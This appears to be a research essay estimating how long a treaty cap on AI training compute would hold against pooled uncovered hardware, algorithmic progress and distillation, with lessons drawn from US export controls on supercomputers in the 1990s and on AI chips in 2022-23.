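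Two analyses suggest that the true figure is lower. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5 than on its predecessor because extra post-training on a smaller model brought larger gains for the money. Epoch expected later models to return to the old trend, though perhaps not for long. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) finds that the actual fivefold yearly growth is too fast to maximise a developer's profit under most of its assumptions.

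Vladimir Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a flagship model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. This is an informed guess based on how many chips developers could use and how large a model those chips can run, and it falls near the middle of the range. If training were capped at that level, uncovered hardware could match a capped run in 27 years under the central scenario.

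Outsiders can seldom do much better than this. When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the amount of data, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from benchmark scores and marks the result as low-precision, as it did with its figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus. Benchmark scores have become a weaker guide to compute since developers learned to get more out of post-training, as the comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor shows.

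Inspectors with access to the developers' records could narrow the range, but they would still have to agree on what to count. *Slowdown After 2028* puts Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP each if xAI and OpenAI trained them in 16-bit arithmetic, and at about twice that if they used 8-bit. Epoch AI also asks whether a developer that trains a small model on a larger model's outputs should include the larger model's compute in the total. Developers would have a motive to count more compute, because a larger past run would mean a higher cap for everyone.

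Uncovered hardware could match a training run capped at 5 × 10^26 FLOP by about 2050 in the central scenario and about 2040 in the fast one. For a cap of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the dates are about 2060 and 2047. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be matched sooner, and many existing models already exceed it. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

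### Which input matters most

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the wait under a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The central estimate is 23 years.

| Input changed | Value that delays the crossing | Years | Value that hastens it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share | 0.0001% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Yearly growth | 10% | 53 | 45% | 14 |
| Starting stock | 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 28 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 18 |
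| Run length | Three months | 29 | Three years | 18 |

The usable share and the growth rate matter far more than the other two. A tenfold change in the usable share moves the date by ten years, whatever the cap. A change in the growth rate instead alters the wait proportionally. Every wait is 2.3 times as long in the slow scenario as in the central one, and 40% shorter in the fast scenario. The usable share is therefore the larger source of uncertainty for caps below about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the growth rate is the larger source above that level.

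The two-year figure in the table is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that an organisation has bought about 1% of the world's uncovered computing speed and hidden it from inspectors. If volunteers matched Folding@home's record, the wait would be 18 years. Small sets of AI chips are more likely to bring the date forward. If 1% of all AI chips were in such sets, usable speed would nearly double, and uncovered hardware would match a capped run about three years sooner. If a tenth of the AI chips retired around 2030 were not destroyed, the match would come about four years sooner, because those chips are about ten times as useful for training as home computers of the same rated speed.

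Researchers agree fairly well about past growth. Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance improves by 35% a year, with a range of 25% to 47%, and *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* uses the same institute's figure of 37%. If a freeze didn't change the 35% rate and hardware spending stayed the same, the wait for 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be 17 years. Most of the uncertainty about growth is therefore about how a freeze would affect the chip industry, which we can't determine from past data.

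The length of the run matters less than one might expect for a secret project with no competitors. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* argues that very long runs lose out to runs that start later, with better hardware and algorithms. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* works through the simplest case, where a developer with a fixed deadline buys chips once and then trains until the deadline. Waiting lets the developer buy better chips but leaves less time to use them. If hardware improves at a continuous rate r per year, a short delay of d years raises the speed per dollar by a fraction r × d and shortens the remaining time, L years, by a fraction d ÷ L. The gain and loss balance when L = 1/r, so at r = 0.281 the best length is 42.6 months.

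Epoch AI's more recent estimate is much shorter, at 8.6 months, because it includes threefold yearly progress in algorithms as well as progress in hardware. The continuous yearly rates are about 1.10 for algorithms and 0.30 for hardware, and dividing 1 by their sum gives 0.71 years. A one-year run is therefore a sensible assumption if algorithms keep improving, but somewhat short if they don't.

The same trade-off applies to a pool that keeps the hardware it starts with. At 25% annual growth, the run that finishes earliest lasts about four and a half years. For a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it could begin 16 years from now and end after 20 and a half, while a one-year run would end after nearly 24. The longer run would finish about three years sooner, but its organisers would have to keep an illegal project going for more than four years instead of one.

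### Is a limit of 16 H100s too strict?

One reader of the MIRI proposal objected online that the cluster limit is too low. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with that much compute already exist and have not caused a catastrophe, so the reader saw little reason to forbid slightly larger clusters. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a limit of 64 H100s would be enough to keep an undeclared cluster about 50 years away from the frontier.

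The arithmetic is right, and memory limits strengthen the objection. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to train a model of roughly 80 billion parameters in the usual way. Frontier models are much larger, so nobody could repeat a frontier run on such a cluster, even with unlimited time.

One of the drafters answered that the disagreement is mostly about the cap. They want to prevent new runs of 10^24 FLOP, which are 500 times smaller, and they would assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the time. A cluster at the limit of 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months at full rated speed, or 15 months at 40%, which many companies would consider an ordinary schedule.

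A treaty's cap and its cluster limit therefore have to be chosen together. To keep the same two-year delay at full rated speed, the limit can rise in proportion to the cap:

| Training cap | Cluster limit for a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 |

The best argument for a looser treaty is that, with a cap at the frontier, inspectors would only have to find clusters of around ten thousand chips, which is far easier than finding clusters of 16. This argument depends on the danger level being well above the frontier, because such a treaty would let anyone with a few thousand chips train models up to the frontier.

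A higher limit would also leave more AI chips unsupervised, and these are the chips that would contribute most to a pool. The objection considers only one cluster working alone, but with a limit of 8,000 H100-equivalents, thirteen undeclared clusters could together have more than 100,000. Linking them would be illegal, but at 40% of their rated speed they could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

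Post-training would be a reason to keep the limit low even if the cap on new models were much higher. The 2,000-year figure applies to training a model from scratch, but the owner of 64 H100s could add 10^23 FLOP of post-training to a published model in less than three weeks.

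## How much sooner does the date come if algorithms keep improving?

If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a pool of uncovered hardware could match the capability of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about four years. Matching the run's FLOP would take 23 years. A freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress, especially if governments also banned research on better methods. Under a freeze, matching the run's capability would plausibly take three to twelve years, and it could take less time if the pool's organisers trained their model on the outputs of existing ones.

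### Matching the capability instead of the FLOP

The crossing dates so far are for the legal cap, which is set in FLOP regardless of how good the resulting model is. Better algorithms don't change those dates, but they would let a pool match a capped run's capability sooner.

Let p be the factor by which the necessary FLOP falls each year. A capability that took C FLOP when the freeze began takes only C / p^t after t years. The pool grows as before, so it matches that capability when

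S u L g^t = C / p^t

Solving for t gives

t = ln(C / (S u L)) / (ln g + ln p)

If algorithms don't improve, p is 1 and ln p is zero, so the formula is the same as before. In the rougher calculation based on AI Impacts' 2023 stock, the time until a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run falls from 14 years to 5.5 years at p = 1.5, 2.7 years at p = 3 and 1.4 years at p = 10.

The next table uses the central pool, with a usable share of 0.001% and growth of 25% a year. It shows how many years after the end of 2026 the pool could first begin a one-year run that matches each reference run. The reference runs use the methods of late 2026.

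| Reference run | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 3 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 23 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 26 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 33 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

Each row can also represent the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Someone who thinks that would take 10^27 FLOP with late-2026 methods can read the wait from the 10^27 row, whatever the treaty's cap is. Lowering the cap would restrain legal developers but not those who already ignore it.

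When algorithms improve this quickly, hardware growth has little effect on the date. At p = 3, the wait for 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 4.2 years in the slow hardware scenario and 3.4 years in the fast one, compared with 53 and 14 years without algorithmic progress. A tenfold error in the usable share moves the date by less than two years instead of ten.

Unlike better chips, better algorithms would also let the owner of 16 H100-equivalents achieve more within the treaty's limit. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster completes 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, or 1/2,500 of the reference run of 5 × 10^26. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in 19 years at p = 1.5 and in 7 years at p = 3. Scher and colleagues give this as a main reason for restricting research. With threefold yearly progress, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large as the year before for the same assurance, and ordinary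 consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. By the same formula, a single top gaming card would match the reference run in about nine years at p = 3, if its owner could somehow train a large model in so little memory.

### Why estimates of p differ

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the FLOP needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes p about 2.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares this with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices for open models estimated about 3.

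Other estimates are much further apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, reports values from 1.1 to 300 a year. Researchers mostly use one of two approaches. The first is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute and draw a line through those models over time. Few models qualify for each line, so one outlier can produce a rate of 30,000 a year. The second is to fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. The 2024 study did this, but it assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

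None of these estimates fully includes post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. With post-training included, the essay's best guess is a p of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Its author considers the evidence shoddy and says the guess might be different on another day.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher (2025) separates progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on outputs from the model they are copying. It is the relevant rate when compute outside the treaty is used to match a frozen frontier.

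Scher picked a series of scores on a benchmark index and, for each score, drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The lines gave values of p from 2 to 30,000, with a median of 16 and an average of about 60 when weighted by his confidence in each line. Taking other evidence into account, he expected p to be about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

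Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. He suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that explanation but still thinks the method overestimates catch-up, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute each time they run. But he agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up.

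The estimate of p depends heavily on the starting model, as shown by Epoch AI's table of open and closed models, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, after a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot reached 148.2 the following January with Kimi K2.5, using 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Measured between those two models, compute fell 86-fold in under seven months, which would make p more than 3,000. Most of that saving was not due to the passage of time, because only 16 days after Grok 4, Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.8 with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Measured from that Qwen model to DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 146.5 in December with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, p is only 1.5. Neither estimate of p is very reliable, since the scores are uncertain by several points and the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

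The central pool could complete 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than half the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. If the goal were only to match Grok 4, uncovered hardware would already be close. The waits in the table are longer because a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run using late-2026 methods would produce a much better model than Grok 4.

### Do small developers miss out on the gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, although multiplying the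 separate savings predicts 21.7. With generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total saving stayed below 100-fold.

Most of the missing savings seem to come from two changes that matter more in larger runs: the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as a typical size for notable models of 2023, the total saving is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP it is only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

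Uncovered hardware is well within the range where better algorithms bring large savings. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with little compute have benefited much less from these improvements, but the small runs they describe are far below the scale that matters for a treaty. One RTX 5090 at full rated speed reaches 10^16 FLOP in 48 seconds. A legal cluster of 16 H100s reaches 1.3 × 10^22 in about ten days, and the central pool could do more than 200 times as much in a year.

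If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some capability and a new one needs C / f(C), the team defines the saving at that level as f(C). A pool trying to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore saves a factor of f(5 × 10^26), which is large for the methods that work best at scale. This definition also implies that modest hardware does not reduce the saving, as long as the pool is big enough to finish the smaller run.

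The study gives a better reason to doubt that p would stay high. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew as developers trained larger models, so observers could mistake one invention for a steady stream of new ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of growing transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to slightly older transformers. The reference run in a freeze would already use a transformer, so the pool could not gain that advantage again. Further gains would have to come from new inventions, better data or help from existing models.

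There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The team's largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. Nearly all the models in Scher's data were also transformers already, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the fast catch-up between 2023 and 2025. Better training data probably explains more of it. Epoch AI describes how developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

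### What one gaming card can already run

Home users have benefited quickly from this progress. Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. The home models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on a combined index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

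These figures are for running a finished model, not training one. An RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if each takes only 4 bits. Training the same model in the usual way would need about 640 gigabytes of memory, twenty times what the card has. Even with enough memory, the card could train the model on only about 28 billion tokens in a year at its full rated speed, whereas Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion.

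Epoch AI also measured the lag while both groups of models were improving. Home models would catch up with a frozen frontier only if someone kept making better small models, and so far companies have trained most of the good ones in data centres. If a treaty froze training at the frontier of late 2026, companies could keep improving small models, and a home model might match the frozen frontier within a year or two. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company could still train a 40-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, but under the MIRI draft it could use only approved techniques, so home models might improve very little.

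### How a freeze would change the rate

A low cap would make better algorithms harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so researchers without large computers could overlook it. They expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. A freeze at the frontier would slow it much less, because developers could still test new ideas in runs of 10^26 FLOP.

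Existing models would have the opposite effect. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the original training compute. Developers could keep distilling during a freeze because existing models would remain available.

Distillation is a one-time reduction in the compute needed, so it narrows the gap instead of raising p. A tenfold reduction would shorten the wait for 5 × 10^26 FLOP from 23 years to 12 with no other algorithmic progress, and from 8 years to a little over 4 at p = 1.5. Distillation requires an existing strong model. A reader of Scher's post suggested that rapid catch-up would be less worrying for governance if distillation explained it. Distillation could help a pool approach the capability of the best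 existing models, but it would be much less useful for going beyond them, so a danger level above the frozen frontier would remain harder to reach.

AI systems that do research could raise p even if no human worked on algorithms. *The Closing Window* warns that such systems could find better methods without any further training, so a cap on training would not prevent this. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is more than a year old, and *The Closing Window* says companies are racing to automate AI research. The later a treaty begins, the more capable the permitted models will be.

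It is uncertain whether automated AI research would accelerate itself. Economists model this with a number for how well additional research effort turns into better software. If the number is above one, each improvement in the automated researchers leads to a larger one, and progress in the model speeds up without limit. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. Epoch AI notes that the need for large experiments could also hold automated researchers back. A strict cap would make that obstacle larger, but automated researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments.

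### Could a research ban hold?

The MIRI draft would restrict the research that matters most to this date. Its Article VIII covers new training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase capability or reduce the compute needed, and the design of better AI chips. A new office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

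The best reason to think a ban could work is that few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists. Most researchers want a legal job and a reputation among colleagues, so banning only funding and publication would probably stop a lot of work. Even imperfect enforcement would slow progress if researchers had to work in small groups without sharing results.

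But many more people could contribute. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project but admit that a small one might need only a few researchers and common hardware. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Some governments might also keep inspectors out of classified programmes, so rivals could not tell whether secret research was going on.

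Improvements to data would be especially hard to police. A company that filters text or pays experts to write practice problems may not look like an AI laboratory, and much of its work also has permitted uses. The draft seems broad enough to cover data prepared for general-purpose training, but inspectors would have to judge what the data was for.

A leak would also be almost impossible to reverse, because a published method stays known. One important discovery could undo years of successful enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress, and Gundlach and colleagues give a far higher figure at large scale. Scher and colleagues suggest that much more efficient methods exist, because humans learn from much less data than current models do. Someone might also find an entirely different approach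 to AI that needs little compute.

The values of p below are judgements, because no government has tried to stop this kind of research. Each wait is the time the central pool needs to match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run that used late-2026 methods.

| Circumstances | p | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, research ban mostly holds | 1.2 | 12 |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, ban leaks | 2 | 5.5 |
| Cap at the frontier, research stays legal | 5 | 3 |
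| AI systems do much of the research without restriction | 10 or more | 2 or less |

The value of 5 is between the historical figure of about 3 and Epoch AI's best guess of 10. The first two values leave out distillation, and a tenfold saving from it would shorten the waits for those values to about seven and three years.

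## How long did earlier government limits on computing power last?

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the limits the United States placed on exports of fast computers. Few of those limits lasted long, and the average was 22 months. Between 1991 and 2002 the government raised the limit for its main countries of concern seven times, from 195 to 190,000 million operations per second. Officials usually raised it because companies had begun to sell machines of that speed in large numbers. In 2006 the government also stopped using that unit.

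### The unit and the limits

The controls were meant to keep potential adversaries from using American computers to design weapons or break codes. Exporters needed a licence for any machine above the limit, which was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware alone, mainly from how fast it did each kind of arithmetic and the length of the numbers it worked with. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s in the long number formats that scientists use. A current top gaming card is several hundred times as fast as the last limit, even after adjusting for the shorter formats it uses.

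Until the mid-1980s, the US government controlled nearly all computer sales to communist countries. It lifted controls on the first personal computers in 1985 because manufacturers worldwide were making millions of them. For supercomputers, the United States and Japan at first agreed on a list of about ten named machines. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a little above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

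From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. The dates are when each limit was agreed or announced, and the regulations usually followed some months later.

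| Agreed or announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | | 30 months |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | 22 months |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold | 45 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold | 12 months |
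| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | 52 months, then a new unit |

The limit rose by about 92% a year over this period, faster than consumer hardware improved. A desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip reached about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000, which implies growth of 36% to 56% a year. The limit therefore went from about nine times a new desktop's performance in July 1999 to between 16 and 32 times in 2004. This suggests that part of the rise was a choice to relax the controls after the Cold War. The wider gap between the limit and desktop performance also helps to explain why the last limit stood for more than four years.

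### When a limit is worth having

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, was the most careful attempt to set such a limit. It rests on three premises: some national security problems need fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control those computers. A limit has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and nobody can enforce it if the third is false.

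These premises set a range for the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control or that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A limit below that speed burdens honest sellers without stopping determined buyers. The upper bound is the lowest speed needed for any dangerous application that is still out of reach. A limit above that speed would allow sales of computers fast enough for that application. If uncontrollable computers become fast enough for every dangerous application, no useful limit is left.

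Whether governments can control a computer depends on factors such as its size, how many units are made, how many dealers sell it and whether buyers can add processors later. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new model became uncontrollable two years after its launch, and so put the lower bound for controls at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, a growth rate of at least a third a year. That is close to the 30% annual growth estimated earlier for today's uncovered stock.

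Weapons research that relied on fast computers needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations needed at least about 10,000. A limit of 7,000 would therefore have worked in 1995, but the study projected that computers whose spread could not be controlled would exceed it in 1997.

The upper bound also moves, because better algorithms reduce the speed that a given application needs, just as they reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. Faster computers also make new applications possible, however. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, well below the limit in force from 1993. Goodman and colleagues suspected that uncontrollable computers could already handle most military applications, or would be able to by 2000.

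According to a Georgia Tech page, the study *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for President Clinton's October 1995 policy. The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 and the military limit at 2,000, and kept the civilian limit until July 1999, about two years after the study expected it to stop working. In *Export Controls* (1998), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the study lacked evidence for calling computers uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them.

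### Ordinary chips and clusters

Goodman and colleagues' forecast turned out too high for single machines. In July 1999, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable, less than half the level they had forecast for the end of that year. Officials may have applied a stricter test of what counts as uncontrollable, so the figures are not fully comparable.

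The forecast was far too low for clusters, because the study had mostly left them out. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a technical committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. That is the nominal speed of about fifty Pentium III desktops. The limit was 28,000 MTOPS when GAO published its review in December 2000. GAO called the whole system ineffective because it controlled single machines, while buyers could link as many small ones as they liked.

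Clusters, like today's volunteer pools, were hard to run. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that people worldwide, including in China and India, had the skills to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, a cluster's owners had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was therefore less useful than a single machine with the same rating.

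Three weeks after that review, Clinton raised the limit to 85,000, just above what clusters had reached. He said he would rather end the controls, because no meaningful standard existed, but a 1998 law required him to keep them.

Officials also struggled to track the computers that the rules did cover. The same law required them to check where exported computers had gone. In January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue, although some of those computers were by then too slow to need a licence. Russia had also evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and moving them to a civilian centre took two years of negotiation.

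### The official reasons for each revision

Officials mostly justified the revisions by pointing to what was on the market. In July 1999 the White House expected tens of thousands of computers at 2,000 MTOPS to be available within months, and single chips above that speed by early 2000. In its review, it had looked for a policy that would work for at least six months, and the new civilian limit lasted seven.

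At the same time, the government raised a separate limit on ordinary processors from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) explained that it did so because almost every personal computer contained such a processor. In 2003 the government removed controls on most of these processors. IT World Canada reports that the limit on whole computers rose to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 because companies were about to sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, and because foreign suppliers would offer such systems if American ones did not.

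Computer makers pressed for each increase in the limit and then asked for another. In *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, a statement from the industry coalition CCRE, the head of IBM welcomed a new limit but called it a short-term fix that faster chips would soon make obsolete.

The auditors objected that availability shows a limit is hard to enforce but does not show that dropping it is harmless. They testified in May 2000 that the government had not said clearly which security interests it was protecting at each speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of raising the limit to 190,000. Goodman, Wolcott and a third researcher had concluded in a 1998 follow-up that neither they nor the government knew enough to assess which countries could make good use of fast computers. In the Stanford framework's terms, officials tracked the lower bound but had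 only a vague idea of the upper one.

By then few people defended the unit, since it measured both clusters and new processor designs poorly. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement. The United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new unit counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in weighted trillions per second. AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on much shorter numbers, so the unit would later miss most of the performance that makes them useful for training.

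### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

In the autumn of 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a home computer, as a supercomputer that the government treated as a weapon. TechJunkie puts the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. The United States restricted the computer's export but did not ban it outright. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in force since August, civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries could buy machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers there still needed a licence for machines above 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters also had to notify the government before each sale of a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to anyone in those countries, and officials then had ten days to object.

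That procedure was workable for a supercomputer maker with a few customers, but it was close to a ban for a computer sold in shops. An Associated Press article quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) reports that there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not market the G4 until the rules changed in January. In *Apple G4*, Dyson (1999) forwarded a message from an Apple dealer in Russia that describes the company as still trying to get a licence. The notification level rose to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000, which ended the problem after less than five months.

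Japan controlled exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 under its own law, separately from the American limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported in April 2000 that Japan's trade ministry wanted export permits for the console because its image processing resembled that of missile guidance systems. Shipments worth more than $472 needed a permit, so even two consoles, at $376 each, were over the threshold. Sony had sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan since March. Hong, writing in the trade press, adds that the ministry had first acted in March because of the console's encryption.

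Company officials told Widescreen Review that the controls meant little more than extra paperwork. The ministry soon reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and simplified the procedure. Neither government seems to have seriously considered blocking exports of a mass-market product, and both changed their rules within months.

### The AI-chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting sales of AI chips to China. It used the same measure as the MIRI draft, which is speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the score threshold was about 0.3 H100s.

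Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale within days of the rule and exceeded the speed limit, scoring about 5,300 in its fastest 16-bit mode. It was still exempt because gaming cards have no such fast links. Nvidia also used the link condition to keep selling to Chinese data centres, with versions of its AI chips that were just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

A year later the department dropped the link condition and kept the 4,800 threshold. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres remained unrestricted if they scored below 4,800. If they scored 4,800 or more, exporters had to notify the government before selling them to China, and officials could then demand a licence.

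The RTX 4090 was about 10% over the limit. This time the government left the limit unchanged, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. It did the same with the RTX 5090, which scores about 6,700. A government can therefore maintain a fixed limit on consumer hardware, at least for one destination and for a few years, if it is willing to accept the lost sales. The first version of the rule lasted only 12 months before it was revised, which shows how quickly a badly chosen measure can fail.

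### Where the comparison fails

The 22-month average is too pessimistic as a forecast for a training cap, because a cap restricts what people do with the machines they own, not who may buy them as an export limit does. The G4 became a problem for the export rules on the day Apple announced it. A faster gaming card does not break a training cap, however many people buy it, until enough owners pool their cards for a forbidden run.

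Officials also expected to raise the export limits. They wanted to keep a lead over other countries' militaries without hurting American companies, so the limits could rise with the market and still serve their purpose. A treaty's cap is meant to stay fixed or fall, because the amount of computing power needed to train a dangerous AI does not rise when shops sell faster computers. Increases like those that were routine in 2000 would each use up part of the treaty's safety margin.

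Under the earlier limits, American companies could always argue that foreign rivals would make the sale instead. A treaty that bound all the main producers would weaken that argument, though manufacturers would still want to sell faster cards.

The old limits are a better guide to a treaty's limit on undeclared clusters, because that limit applies to owning hardware and, like the export limits, is set in operations per second. The treaty limit starts further above consumer hardware, since 16 H100-equivalents equal 76 of today's best gaming cards, while the export limit of July 1999 equalled about nine ordinary desktops. But the export limits came under pressure long before one desktop could reach them, because companies put several ordinary chips in a server and users linked ordinary machines together. A treaty could come under the same pressure well before a single gaming card reaches the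 cluster limit, which might take 14 to 19 years.

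## How long does a cap stay meaningful, and what would extend it?

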